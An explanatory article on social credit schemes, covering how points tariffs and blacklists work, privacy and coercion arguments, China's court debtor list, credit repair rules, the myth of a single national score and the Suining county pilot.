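# Social credit systems: China's record and the proposals for community-run alternatives

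## How behaviour-scoring schemes work

A social credit scheme records several kinds of everyday conduct and rewards or penalises people based on that record. For example, a town might deduct points from residents who park on the pavement, add points for giving blood and sell cheaper bus passes to the residents with the most points. Government agencies also run a social credit scheme, even without calculating scores, if they pool their lists of debtors, tax evaders and polluters and ban everyone listed from high-speed trains.

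The name comes from China, where the State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan for a "social credit system" in 2014. Readers abroad often took this to mean one national score per citizen. There is no such score. Researchers at a German institute that studies the country, in MERICS's *China’s Social Credit System in 2021*, found a loose collection of files, lists and local pilots instead. (Social credit is also the name of a monetary theory that the British engineer C. H. Douglas developed after the First World War. It is unrelated.)

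### The parts of a scheme

*Rule of Trust*, by the legal scholars Chen, Lin and Liu, divides the Chinese system into four mechanisms: gathering information, sharing it, labelling people and imposing joint sanctions on them. To compare a ministry's scheme with a parish's or a phone app's, it helps to use more categories and to start before information is gathered, with who is included.

A scheme may cover firms, charities and public offices as well as individuals. It may enrol people automatically, as when a city enrols every adult through the national identity number, or it may require them to sign up. Either way, the operator (the body that sets the rules, keeps the records and applies the consequences) needs a stable way to recognise the same person from one year to the next, so that it can attach records and consequences to the right person.

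An indicator is one item of conduct that the scheme counts, such as a traffic offence or an hour of volunteering. Some indicators are precise, such as "drove through a red light", but others, such as "showed disrespect to neighbours", depend almost entirely on the judgement of whoever fills in the form. The more a scheme uses vague indicators, the more its results depend on one official's opinion.

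Some of the data is already in official records of fines, court judgments and unpaid loans, but people have to observe and report the rest. *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (Cristianini and Scantamburlo, 2019) distinguishes scores based on measured acts from reputation scores, in which people rate one another as Uber passengers rate their drivers. If someone disputes an entry, an operator can check a speeding record against the camera footage but has only the rater's word for a two-star rating.

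Parts of a scheme can be automated. Cameras or phones can collect the data, software can match a court's records to a housing office's, and a model can predict from the record what a person will do next. None of this is necessary, and a clerk can do all the arithmetic below. MERICS called China's social credit system the least digitised of the country's technology-driven monitoring programmes. It said the system relied heavily on human investigations and reports, and that "digitalisation" there could mean little more than uploading spreadsheets.

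The operator then has to decide how much each indicator counts. A points tariff is a published list that gives every indicator a fixed number of points, added or deducted. Most of the technical literature on choosing these numbers is about ranking countries. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, a 2008 manual from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the OECD, describes weights as "essentially value judgements" whatever method produces them. Giving every indicator the same points does not avoid the judgement, because if a tariff has twelve lines on traffic and two on looking after relatives, traffic dominates the result. Overlapping lines also count the same act twice, as when a resident loses points for an unpaid fine and again for the court order about that fine.

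A scheme produces a score, usually divided into bands, or a place on a list. The consequences can be material, such as cheaper heating or a refused loan, or they can bring attention, such as extra inspections or a photograph on the town noticeboard. The operator may apply them alone or rely on others to do so. In China, when one agency lists someone, several agencies penalise them, a practice known as joint punishment.

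A person with a negative record can appeal or seek credit repair. In an appeal, they argue that the record is wrong. Credit repair lets someone whose record is accurate have it removed or shortened, for instance by paying the debt and waiting out a fixed period. If a scheme makes repair easy but appeals hopeless, an innocent person's quickest way to clear their record is to go through repair as if it were accurate.

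Cristianini and Scantamburlo argue that whoever sets the rules for calculating scores has the power to steer the people in the database. The work of running a scheme can be split among several bodies. If a council sets the points for each behaviour, a software firm keeps the records and shops honour the discounts, a resident with a complaint has to find out which of them can fix it. In a decentralised scheme, many independent groups or individuals issue and interpret the records with no single authority in charge, so there may be no one to complain to.

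### From points to a band

Most points schemes use the same sum:

$$S = S_0 + \sum_i p_i n_i$$

Here $S_0$ is the number of points everyone starts with, $p_i$ is the tariff's entry for indicator $i$ (positive or negative), and $n_i$ is how many times the operator has recorded that indicator for this person. When the indicators come from several areas of life, $S$ is a multivariate score. The score also depends heavily on how long entries count, since an old offence stays in the sum permanently unless entries lapse after a set period, such as two years.

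The operator then sets cut-off points that divide the scores into bands, often labelled with letters. Rewards and penalties depend on the band, so someone at a cut-off can lose a benefit by losing one point, while someone in the middle of a band can lose thirty points and keep the same benefits.

In a hypothetical town, every resident starts with 500 points. An hour of reading to children at the library adds 2 points, and dumping a load of rubble in the river subtracts 40. Residents with 520 or more points are in band A, those with 480 to 519 are in band B, and those below 480 are in band C and lose the right to rent an allotment.

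| Resident | Hours of reading | Loads dumped | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0 | 500 | B |
| Boris | 0 | 1 | 460 | C |
| Clara | 20 | 1 | 500 | B |
| David | 60 | 2 | 540 | A |

Clara has offset the penalty for dumping rubble, so her score is the same as Anna's, even though Anna has never dumped anything. David has dumped twice and ranks above both of them.

By putting both items on one scale and agreeing to add the points, the town hall decided, perhaps without anyone intending it, that twenty hours of reading makes up for a load of rubble. The Joint Research Centre points out that weights in an additive index work as constant rates of exchange, though people tend to think of them as measures of importance. David therefore needs the same twenty hours to offset his tenth load as his first. Letting people offset bad acts with good ones is defensible up to a point, since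 a scheme should perhaps let them make amends. But Clara's reading does nothing for the river, and the scheme would have given her the same points if she had dumped the rubble outside the library.

Other formulas make it harder for a high mark to offset a low one. Suppose the town marked each resident from 0 to 10 on care for the river and again on service to neighbours. A resident with 2 for the river and 8 for service would have the same plain average as one with 5 for both. If the town instead multiplied the two marks and took the square root (a geometric mean), the first resident would get 4 and the second 5. To reach 5 through service alone, the first would need a service mark of 12.5, which is above the maximum. To prevent offsetting altogether, an operator has to keep the scores separate or let a grave offence lower a resident's band whatever the total. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing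 China’s “National Model” Social Credit System* reports that one Chinese city does the latter for 71 severe offences.

### Prescribing and predicting

Social credit scores and financial credit scores measure different things, so it is misleading to explain social credit, as people often do, as a credit score extended to the rest of life. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *What is a credit score?* defines a credit score as a prediction of credit behaviour, such as how likely someone is to repay a loan on time. The score is typically based on bill-paying history, current debt, the age and type of accounts, and recent applications for credit.

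A credit score is a prediction that lenders can check against whether borrowers repay. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2022), a scoring system counts as statistically sound only if its developers based it on a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from the recent past, validated it by accepted statistical methods, and revalidate it periodically to maintain its predictive ability. The Federal Reserve notes that even the best-rated loans might default and the worst-rated might be repaid. Over thousands of loans, though, a lender can see whether low scorers default more often than high scorers.

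A points tariff can't be tested for accuracy, because the operator uses it to tell residents how it wants them to behave. People can call the tariff unjust, disproportionate or silly, but no later event could show that the penalty for running a red light should have been 20 points rather than 5. An operator could measure whether fewer people run red lights after the tariff is introduced. That would be evidence about the policy, but it wouldn't show whether a person with 540 points is more trustworthy than one with 460.

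The distinction is less clear in practice. *The Off-Label Use of Consumer Credit Ratings* (Rona-Tas, 2017) traces American credit scoring to the Second World War, when banks lost their skilled credit officers and gave untrained staff a scorecard to follow. Statistical methods came later. Credit scores also change the conduct they measure, because borrowers who know what counts will adjust their behaviour. A low score can even help cause the default it predicts, since it makes loans more expensive and so harder to repay. The default then counts as a successful prediction, so passing the regulator's test is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks. The reverse confusion seems worse, as when an employer reads "band C" as a forecast that the applicant will steal, because no one has ever checked that forecast.

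### Scores, lists and ledgers

A blacklist marks people or firms for penalties, and a redlist marks them for rewards. Neither needs a score. One act that meets the criterion is enough to put a person on the list, and volunteering doesn't offset it. The operator therefore avoids the absurdities of using points to trade one kind of act against another. But a list doesn't distinguish degrees of misconduct, so someone who narrowly meets the criterion can face the same penalties as the worst offender. How harsh a list is depends mostly on how many others consult it and how a person gets off it.

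A ledger of exchanges is another kind of record, showing what members owe one another. If a neighbourhood group notes that Anna gave Boris two hours of gardening, Anna is two hours up and Boris two hours down. Boris can clear his balance by doing two hours of work for anyone in the group. The balance doesn't measure whether he is honest or kind. Someone makes a judgement of character when they treat it as a sign of what Boris is like, for example by concluding that he is lazy when he has been ill. A ledger can therefore become a scoring scheme without any change to the bookkeeping, for instance when a landlord asks to see it to judge a tenant.

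### Privacy, autonomy and discrimination

Critics of social credit usually have one of three harms in mind, and a scheme can do well on one and badly on another.

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. Patients can therefore tell doctors things, and taxpayers can report their earnings, without losing privacy. She judges a flow by five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it passes (the "transmission principle"). All five fit what people expect when the police send a resident's speeding fine to a traffic court, but the recipient and the terms are new if a scheme passes the same fine to a landlord. On this view, a flow may be inappropriate even if the person signed a consent form, so voluntary schemes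 need to justify their flows as much as compulsory ones do.

Autonomy, as used here, covers how far a scheme steers conduct and whether a person can refuse. Defenders of a scheme often point out that it only gives rewards. Kiener's *Coercion* explains that, in philosophy, a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. The distinction therefore depends on the baseline used for comparison. Robert Nozick distinguished two baselines, what would normally happen and what morally ought to happen. Suppose the invented town raises every bus fare by a third and then gives band A the old price. Compared with last year's fares, this is a penalty on bands B and C. After ten years the higher fare is normal, so the discount is an offer by the first baseline, though perhaps not by the second if residents were entitled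 to the old fare all along. Some philosophers hold that even a true offer can coerce. Joel Feinberg thinks it does so when refusing would leave the person with an unacceptable consequence, as might happen if a hungry town offered food parcels only to band A. David Zimmerman thinks an offer coerces when whoever makes it is actively keeping the person from something better.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* defines discrimination, as a first approximation, as acts, practices or policies that impose a relative disadvantage on people because they belong to a salient social group, such as a race, religion or sex. It can be direct, as when a bar refuses to serve Roma, or indirect, as when a neutral rule unintentionally falls harder on one group. For example, a scheme that rewards volunteering only on Saturdays leaves observant Jews behind their neighbours. Because the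 disadvantage is relative, a scheme that only gives rewards can still discriminate. Harvard's quota on Jewish students in the early twentieth century gave Jewish applicants a chance of admission, but discriminated against them by giving Christ等 applicants a better one. Finding such a disadvantage requires comparing groups as well as reading the rules, and showing that it is wrongful requires a further argument.

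### Spillover and exit cost

Two features of a scheme make all three harms larger. One is spillover, the use of a record from one area of life to decide something in an unrelated one. Rona-Tas studied it in American credit scores, which car insurers, landlords and employers also began to use. He called this "off-label use", a term borrowed from medicine, and described two ways it does damage. First, a bank can tolerate errors in its scores because they roughly cancel out over many customers, but they add up for the individual. A false entry that makes a loan more expensive also raises the customer's insurance premium and makes it harder to get a flat or a job. Second, spillover creates feedback, because someone who misses a payment and then pays more for insurance, or loses a job offer over it, has less money for the next payment.

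Rona-Tas grants, however, that wider penalties discipline borrowers powerfully, provided borrowers understand the consequences of a missed payment. Joint punishment rests on roughly the same reasoning. Spillover developed later in credit scoring, whereas social credit schemes often include it by design.

Exit cost is what a person loses by leaving a scheme or the group that runs it. A scheme may be officially voluntary but have an exit cost so high that hardly anyone could leave. Cristianini and Scantamburlo describe how this can happen without anybody ordering it, through what they call "gravitational pull". The more people a system covers, the more a person loses by staying out. Once nearly everyone is in, each member has reason to stay because the others do, even if many of them would rather the system did not exist. Their example is ORCID numbers, which began as a way to tell apart researchers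 with the same name. Many journals now require one, and the numbers link authors to citation indices, so they could gradually turn into a score that no academic can decline.

A large membership can make a scheme hard to leave, but a scheme with only forty members can also be very hard to leave if they include a person's employer, customers and in-laws.

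## China's national programme and its blacklists

Participation in China's social credit system is involuntary, but the people who first worked on it wanted to help businesses judge strangers. In 1999 the businesswoman Huang Wenyun, who had found other Chinese firms hard to trust, sent Premier Zhu Rongji a report that drew on her research into American credit management. Zhu ordered the central bank to act. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which Huang helped to fund, did fieldwork in the United States and Europe, translated 17 American credit-reporting laws and finished *National Credit Management System* in January 2000.

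Lin Junyue, a member of that group, became one of the main thinkers behind social credit. He reportedly said that China needs the system because it has no churches to enforce morality. The attribution is unconfirmed, and the remark fits poorly with the early work, which began with the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US law on consumer credit reports. It fits later official thinking better. MERICS found that from 2011 the aims shifted from rating borrowers to curing a broad set of social and political ills, amid complaints that the reform era had left a moral vacuum. *Trust is good, control is better*, a Leiden University dissertation, likewise describes the system as a response to a perceived moral crisis.

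The Communist Party announced at its 2002 congress that it would build a social credit system, but it had no clear picture of what the finished system would be. In 2003 the State Council called for a basic framework within five years, but officials missed most of their targets. The financial part made more progress. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, opened a Credit Reference Center in 2006, and by 2019 the center held basic records on 990 million people.

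The State Council's 2014 planning outline covered commerce, government affairs, the courts and "social integrity". It set 2020 as the target date for a fully working mechanism of rewards and punishments, credit records covering the whole of society, and basic laws and standards. It included no plan for an overall score for each citizen and no settled definition of "credit". MERICS found that official documents used related terms with meanings ranging from financial creditworthiness to obedience to the law to plain honesty. It also counted 47 institutions involved in the system, some of them with conflicting aims. Local officials could apply the term to almost any priority they had. During the pandemic, several cities blacklisted people who evaded quarantine or refused a temperature check.

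Since 2019 the central government has tried to restrict the programme's use of records and penalties. In July 2019 a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency that leads the programme with the central bank, said that personal scores could be used to reward people but not to punish them. In December 2020 the State Council's General Office told agencies that they needed a basis in law, regulation or central policy before they recorded someone as untrustworthy or penalised them for it. The NDRC then began publishing two national inventories, one of the data that public bodies may put on a credit record and one of the penalties they may apply. In November 2022 it released a draft social credit law for public comment.

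### The rules in late 2026

Four years later, the draft does not seem to have become law. The legislative plan of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (2026) lists 15 bills to continue with, 19 to take up for the first time and a further group to prepare, and none of them is a social credit law. The bills that People's Daily (2026) listed before the August session, in *Legislative Affairs Commission Reports on Draft Laws for Review*, do not include one either.

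The programme is based on policy documents. The broadest recent one is the *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System*, which the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued on 21 March 2025. It describes social credit as a basic institution of the market economy and starts with the government's own conduct. A department that breaks commitments made in procurement or to attract investors is to have this recorded and face limits on applying for public funds and awards.

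Cities also pass their own rules. The *Chaoyang Social Credit Regulations* (Chaoyang municipal legislature, 2026) define social credit as the state of acting in good faith and meeting one's legal or contractual obligations. Liaoning province approved them in July 2026.

The 2026 editions of the two national inventories cover 13 categories of data and 14 penalties and are valid for two years, according to GMT8 Press (2026) in *National Development and Reform Commission*. They replaced the 2025 editions, which had the same numbers of categories and penalties. According to the NDRC's explanatory note to the 2025 data catalogue, the 13 categories include registration details, court judgments and their enforcement, administrative decisions, professional titles, contract performance, official honours for honesty and any information a business volunteers about itself. Public bodies could collect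 other data for their work but could not use it as credit information.

The NDRC's note to the 2025 penalty list sorts the 14 penalties by who applies them and how hard they bite:

- Public bodies can take away rights or add duties, by limiting a person's access to an industry, to certain posts, to some kinds of spending, to foreign travel or to further schooling.
- Public bodies can also withhold favours or pay closer attention. They can refuse subsidies, awards and simplified procedures, or inspect a firm more often.
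- Other organisations, such as credit-rating firms, can put the record in their own reports.

The schooling item refers to a penalty under the Military Service Law, not a punishment for debtors' children. People who refuse conscription can lose the right to continue or resume their studies for two years.

Both notes let agencies go beyond the inventories where a law, a regulation or a policy document of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council allows it. No legislature votes on a central policy document, so the limit constrains a county office much more tightly than it constrains the leadership. This exception qualifies the common account that the centre has narrowed social credit to conduct covered by law, though that account is mostly right about the direction of the reform.

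China issued a separate list of rewards in November 2026. Wei (2026), in *Two Departments Set Out Incentives for Trustworthiness*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, described more than 200 of them. Government departments can offer honours, faster paperwork and fewer inspections, while airlines provide easier boarding, banks easier finance and internet companies membership perks. The financial news outlet Yicai (2026), in its editorial *Promoting Honesty with More Effective Incentives*, counted 25 kinds of people and organisations that qualify. Yicai interpreted the year's penalty list as an attempt to stop local governments and ministries from multiplying punishments, and to stop one lapse from affecting a person for life.

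### Four systems and no citizen score

What foreigners call "the" social credit system is at least four kinds of arrangement with different operators.

| System | Operator | What it records | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklists and redlists | Courts and government agencies | Serious violations, or conduct that officials commend | Joint penalties or rewards from several agencies |
| Financial credit reports | The central bank's Credit Reference Center | Loans and repayments | Easier or harder borrowing |
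| Commercial scores | Private firms, such as Ant's Sesame Credit | Customers' dealings with the firm and its partners | Perks and waived deposits |
| City schemes | Municipal governments | Residents' conduct, often on a points tariff | Mostly local benefits |

These systems have stayed separate, and no single formula combines them into a national citizen score. The central bank's files hold only financial information and have no blacklist attached. In 2015 the bank invited eight companies to prepare for consumer credit reporting, but it licensed none individually, partly because they had conflicts of interest and would not share data with one another. Sesame Credit and its rivals survived as something closer to loyalty programmes.

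Financial credit records are separate from the court blacklists and city schemes, as a recent amnesty shows. Under the People's Bank of China's notice on one-time credit repair (2025), its database stopped displaying overdue personal debts of up to 10,000 yuan each from 2020 to 2025 if the borrower had repaid in full by 31 March 2026. Borrowers did not have to apply. The notice covered only that database, so it did not remove anyone's name from a blacklist or add points to a city score.

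The blacklists are poorly integrated even with one another. MERICS reported that, for various sectoral blacklists, only 10 to 25 per cent of records effectively reached the central social credit databases, and that even the best-standardised databases were less than 90 per cent complete. A foreign company found a serious offence listed under its name on one official platform but not on the other platform where it should also have appeared. These gaps are reassuring for anyone worried about an all-seeing state, but they make it harder for a firm to find out what its record is.

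The programme mainly targets firms, as MERICS found in its review of the first phase, and the measures of 2026 are consistent with that finding. Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) describes plans for uniform rules on rating companies, partly so that small businesses can borrow more easily. The market regulator's new rules for its own blacklist of serious violators took effect on 15 July 2026. According to a LexisNexis notice (2026), they cover what its officials must do after a company has received a relatively severe penalty. Individuals are affected largely through companies. When an agency blacklists a firm, it can also penalise the firm's legal representative and whoever was directly responsible. Party organisations are exempt altogether.

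The national programme includes an official points score for cities. The *City Credit Monitoring and Early-Warning Indicators* (2026) have 27 detailed items. A city earns one point for each of five central policy documents, none of them laws, that it reposts on a government website. It earns another point if it uploads valid water-bill records equal in number to at least 40 per cent of its registered firms. These records count because lenders can use them to judge small businesses.

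### The courts' list of people who do not pay

The best-known blacklist, and the most important for individuals, is the Supreme People's Court's list of "dishonest persons subject to enforcement". It began in 2013 with about 32,000 names. Courts had long struggled to enforce civil judgments, and a debtor could move to another province and carry on trading.

Suppose a court orders a restaurant owner to pay a supplier 80,000 yuan and she does not pay. The supplier asks the court to enforce the judgment. The court sends her a notice to pay and to declare her property, with a warning that it may blacklist her. It also searches for assets in her name.

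Under the court's rules, as revised in 2017, a judge needs one of six grounds to list a debtor: the debtor can pay but refuses; obstructs enforcement with false evidence, threats or violence; hides or transfers assets; fails to declare property properly; breaks a spending order; or backs out of a settlement without good reason. Inability to pay is not supposed to be enough, but a debtor who has nothing and ignores the declaration form can end up on the same list as one who hides assets. If a creditor applies for listing, the court has 15 days to decide. Courts can also list debtors without a request, but they may not list minors.

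After listing a debtor, the court publishes the debtor's name, sex, age and partly masked identity number, along with the debt and the reason for the listing, in a national database that anyone can search. Local courts may also publish the details in newspapers, on television or on a noticeboard. Some have gone further. In January 2019, the high court of Hebei province released a small program inside the messaging app WeChat that showed users the listed debtors within 500 metres of them.

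The travel ban comes from a second instrument, which reporters often confuse with the list. A spending restriction is a separate order, under rules from 2010 that the court tightened in 2015. Judges must impose it on everyone they list, but they may also impose it on a debtor who has simply missed the deadline, so many people who cannot fly are not on the blacklist. The restaurant owner may no longer:

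- take a plane, a soft sleeper, any seat on the fastest class of train or a first-class seat on other high-speed trains;
- spend heavily in star-rated hotels, nightclubs or golf clubs, or go on holiday;
- buy or lavishly renovate property, buy a car that her business does not need or pay large premiums for investment-type insurance;
- send her children to expensive private schools.

If the debtor is a company, the same limits apply to its legal representative, its main managers and whoever actually controls it, though they can ask permission to spend their own money on private matters. The official purpose of the order is to keep debtors from spending money they owe. That explains the ban on golf, but the train ban makes more sense as pressure to pay, since a second-class seat is not a luxury and a slow journey can cost a trader a day's income.

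In January 2016 the NDRC, the Supreme People's Court and 42 other bodies signed a memorandum on joint punishment, under which each would penalise listed debtors in its own field. Yicai's editorial lists the areas where serious offenders still face limits or bans: government funds, tax benefits, public tenders, issuing shares and bonds, honours, the civil service and jobs in public institutions. Chinese leaders have put the principle as "once untrustworthy, restricted everywhere". Some of these measures are clearly linked to the debt, as when a regulator stops someone who ignores judgments from selling bonds to the public. Others, such as the ban on receiving honours, rest only on the general idea that someone dishonest in one thing is dishonest in everything else. Nobody has tested whether that is true of the people on the list.

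If the owner pays, the court must delete her entry within three working days. The same applies if she completes a settlement, or if the supplier asks for deletion and the court agrees. If the court has suspended enforcement because it found nothing to seize, it should remove her after at least two more searches find no assets and nobody offers information about any. A person who can pay but refuses may stay on the list indefinitely. On any other ground, listing lasts two years, and the court can add one to three more for violence or repeated misconduct.

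She can also argue that the listing was wrong. The court that listed her has 15 days to review her request. If it refuses, she has 10 days to apply to the next court up, which has another 15 days to review it. Her name stays public in the meantime. This is quicker than the remedies many administrative systems offer on paper, but the court that may have made the mistake is also the first to review it.

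### How many people, and what goes wrong

Chinese officials usually count instances rather than people, which makes figures about the list easy to misread. By the end of 2018 the courts reported 17.46 million blocked purchases of air tickets and 5.47 million of high-speed rail tickets. Foreign newspapers often reported these as millions of banned travellers, but a debtor who tries to book five flights is counted five times. The *Financial Times* put the number of people on the list at 8.54 million in December 2023, roughly one working-age adult in a hundred, up from 5.7 million in early 2020. The Supreme People's Court told the national legislature in March 2025 that courts had made 2.457 million new listings in 2024, the first fall in ten years, and that 2.821 million entries had ended through credit repair.

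The courts also reported that 3.51 million listed debtors had paid under pressure by the end of 2018. Some surely paid because they wanted to fly again. But the figure has no comparison group, and a debt would also be settled if the court found the debtor's bank account in the same month. The figure supports the claim that many listed people later pay, but gives little indication of how many would have paid anyway.

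Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that the lawyer Li Xiaolin could not fly home from a work trip because a court had blacklisted him after finding his written apology insincere. Sincerity is a vague criterion, and a court cannot check it as easily as it can check whether someone has paid 80,000 yuan.

The defaulter list also affects debtors' children. The spending order bars debtors from sending their children to expensive private schools, on the reasoning that the fees are money the parent owes to somebody else. This is harsh on a child in the middle of a school year, but it has some connection to the debt. MERICS reported that certain public schools went further and refused places to pupils whose parents were on the list, which saves no money for the creditor. Officials have also used the threat of blacklisting in a political dispute. According to MERICS, parents in Inner Mongolia who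 took their children out of schools with a compulsory Mandarin curriculum faced such threats.

### Credit repair outside the courts

Since 1 April 2026, a single set of rules, the *Measures for the Administration of Credit Repair* (2025), has applied to records on the national website, Credit China. The rules divide negative records by severity. Minor records, such as warnings or on-the-spot penalties, should normally not be published, but if the agency insists, they can appear for up to three months. Ordinary records, such as those for fairly large fines, stay up for three months to a year. Serious ones, such as the loss of a licence or an entry on a blacklist, stay up for one to three years. In principle, the website should not publish negative records about individuals, so it is mainly a register of firms, although the courts' database, which is a separate site, does name people.

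A firm can apply for repair once the minimum period is over. It must correct the conduct, meet every obligation the penalty imposed and sign a public promise that its documents are genuine. Credit China passes the application to the agency that made the record, which has three working days to accept it and seven more to decide, with ten extra in complicated cases. If the agency agrees, the website stops publishing and sharing the record, and the penalties attached to it are also meant to end. Nobody may charge a fee. A firm that submits false documents gets a new entry that stays public for three years, during which it cannot repair the old one.

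Private credit agencies that copy data from Credit China must keep their copies up to date, and Credit China's operator can cut off those that do not. This matters because deleting a record from Credit China does little to help the person or company listed if a bank still uses an outdated copy.

Firms can object to a mistaken entry, and the agency responsible should check it within seven working days. But if a firm sues over the underlying penalty, the entry normally stays public until the case ends, and a Chinese court has six months to decide an ordinary administrative case at first instance. A company that pays a disputed fine and waits out the three months can therefore have the entry removed in about fourteen weeks, while one that contests the fine may remain listed for perhaps twice as long.

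### What the published lists contain

For *Clear Sanctions, Vague Rewards*, published in 2019, Severin Engelmann and colleagues analysed 194,829 records of conduct from Beijing's social credit website and 942 reports about citizens' behaviour from Credit China. They found that the material tended to be specific about what people had done wrong but much vaguer about what had earned others praise.

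For a person trying to stay out of trouble, specific blacklists and vague redlists are better than the reverse. Someone who knows the offence can avoid it, whereas a vague blacklist would make people nervous about everything. Vague redlists are still a problem because they leave officials free to reward people they like. The November 2026 list of rewards partly addresses this by naming, for each reward, who qualifies, which department certifies them and who has to deliver it, but the department still has discretion over whom to certify.

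In a second study, from 2021, Engelmann and colleagues collected lists from 30 provincial-level governments and found 273 blacklists and 154 redlists. The lists differed in design, content and how easily the public could open them. Most dealt with law enforcement and industry regulation, but some redlists rewarded political or moral conduct. Officials also added lists quickly when Covid-19 arrived. Both studies looked at what governments published, so they cannot show how often anyone applied the consequences.

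### How the single score entered foreign reporting

Confusion with Sesame Credit helps explain the story of a national score. In an interview that MERICS published as *The social credit system*, the Leiden scholar Rogier Creemers put this confusion first among the errors in foreign coverage. The mistake was easy to make because Sesame Credit launched in 2015, a few months after the planning outline appeared and in the same month that the central bank named its parent among the eight invited companies. Sesame Credit gave users a three-digit score, which the outline did not propose.

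Sesame Credit, a voluntary shopping score, ran from 350 to 950, and the planning period in the State Council's outline ended in 2020. In October 2015 the American Civil Liberties Union mistakenly combined the two, telling its readers that everybody in China was measured on that scale and that participation would become compulsory by 2020.

City pilots then provided examples of residents with actual points, and some reporters took them as previews of a nationwide launch. In October 2016, an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* about a woman ruined by her personal rating gave people a shared image of such a system. By 2018 the claim could spread without a Chinese source, and Mike Pence, then the US vice-president, said China's rulers meant to bring in an Orwellian "social credit score" by 2020.

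Translation also contributed to the mistaken belief in a national score. The Chinese word *xinyong* covers both creditworthiness and trustworthiness, and an English speaker who hears "credit" expects a number. No such score had appeared by the end of 2020, but the correction has never reached as many people as the original story.

### What still troubles the critics

Some writers who reject the myth think that debunking it has made people too relaxed. The system does merely enforce existing law, but MERICS observes that existing law includes censorship rules and a growing body of regulation on civic behaviour, and a blacklist that enforces a bad law makes that law more effective. MERICS also found that other security platforms, more invasive than social credit, had advanced faster and with far fewer limits, so judging Chinese surveillance by the social credit system understates how invasive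 it is.

Joint punishment may also be disproportionate. A court fits an ordinary sentence to the offence, but the weight of a joint punishment depends on how many agencies have agreed to take part, and no single judge looks at the total. The penalty inventory limits the kinds of measure agencies can use, but it doesn't obviously limit how many they can impose on the same person. MERICS found that only a small number of companies and individuals faced these sanctions and that deterrence was a main purpose, but the combined penalties may still be excessive for those on the list.

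The defenders' best argument is that before 2013, a claimant could win in court and still collect nothing. Unpaid suppliers and migrant workers owed wages have rights too, and a court that cannot enforce its orders mainly benefits people who ignore them. This justifies a public list of people who can pay and refuse, and probably some restrictions on their spending. It doesn't justify turning their children away from public schools or listing a man for an unconvincing apology.

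A newer concern is the use of ratings to predict behaviour. In *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns*, the Indian news agency IANS (2026) relayed a *South China Morning Post* account of a study in the *Journal of Sichuan Normal University* by Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate at Sichuan University's law school. By this second-hand account, Lin examined ratings that use data mining to score people's online and offline activities, from which officials estimate risks and future behaviour. He thought the ratings could help agencies work efficiently and find people in need, and cited a platform in Anhui province that matches databases to identify low-income residents for welfare. He also warned that poor data or badly designed models would lead to unfair treatment, and that without strict limits a tool for managing risk could become one for watching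 behaviour.

The study is a legal argument about where such ratings could lead. It agrees with earlier research that the present system is fragmented and that only a limited number of cities rate their residents, so it is not evidence that an AI-run national score exists. Its most interesting point is that a rating may appear to leave a person's rights and duties untouched and still affect how a hospital, lender or welfare office treats them. China's Administrative Penalties Law, revised in 2021, calls for human review of evidence that machines collect, but it applies only to penalties. An official who moves an application down the queue because of a predicted risk has not formally penalised anyone, and the applicant may never learn that there was a rating to contest.

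## City points schemes: Suining, Rongcheng and "Meritown"

Only a small number of places in China scored their residents, but foreign reporters took these schemes for previews of a national launch. Stanford SCCEI counts 19 cities, out of about 330, with a municipal scheme that collects data on residents' behaviour and uses it to both reward and punish them. Suining, a poor county in the rich coastal province of Jiangsu, tried scoring residents in 2010, four years before the State Council published its planning outline.

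### Suining's front page

In 2007 Suining had the third-largest population of Jiangsu's 52 county-level units and the lowest output per head. Its officials partly blamed the residents. In 2009 the county Party committee published a book that called them "fond of arguing, combative and highly litigious", and Zhu Pinwu, the head of the county's credit office, said that the economy could not develop if the government let local customs get out of hand. The Party secretary, Wang Tianqi, had disciplined his own staff first. After a drunk official drove into five children in January 2008, killing two, Wang's administration banned officials from drinking at lunchtime and fired 18 within a year for doing so. Work on a scheme for everyone else began that summer.

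According to *Trust is good, control is better*, Suining county officials ran door-to-door surveys, held meetings with farmers and business owners, collected 5,000 questionnaires and revised the plan 19 times. Critics later pointed out that hardly anyone in Suining seemed to have heard of it.

Every resident started with 1,000 points and could gain or lose between 10 and 100 points for each of 29 listed acts. Residents lost 35 points for breaking the one-child policy, selling counterfeits or clashing with the officers who police street trading. They lost 50 for theft, traffic violations or breaches of family morality, and 100 for spreading false information or libel. The county planned to convert the totals into grades every quarter, with an A for anyone above 970 and a D for anyone below 600. From the starting score, a resident would lose the A after one 35-point deduction but would fall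 to a D only after nine traffic violations or five libels.

The grades were supposed to count when people applied for licences, government contracts or welfare. Wang told reporters that "breaking a promise there will bring you restrictions everywhere", which is very close to the slogan national leaders later used for joint punishment.

Staff began collecting data in January 2010. In March, before the quarter ended, the county published early results to get people interested, printing names, home addresses and scores on the front page of the local newspaper, *Suining Today*, with the reasons for each change in score. The tables covered 1,064 good acts and 1,926 bad ones, among them jaywalking, late gas bills, unpaid loans and second children. Shine's *New evaluation system gets low marks*, a report from a Shanghai newspaper, cites one entry of 20 points for helping to bring in investment and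 another of minus 20 for refusing to pay a telephone bill. Only 24 people in a county of 1.3 million had a C or a D.

Zhu replied to complaints about privacy by saying that his office had withheld well over a thousand of the 3,352 negative entries it collected, including those about prostitution. His reply misses the point of the complaint. A gas company has to know which customers are late paying, and under Nissenbaum's account of privacy nothing is wrong with that. The problem is printing this information in the newspaper next to the customer's address, where neighbours can read it.

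The county had invited the *Southern Metropolis Daily*, a state-owned Guangdong newspaper known for its investigations, and given its reporters exclusive interviews. The paper published a scathing article, and the national press followed. Some writers compared the grades to the "good citizen certificates" that Japanese occupying forces issued during the Second World War. Others said the county was laying down house rules like the head of a family, which a government should not do.

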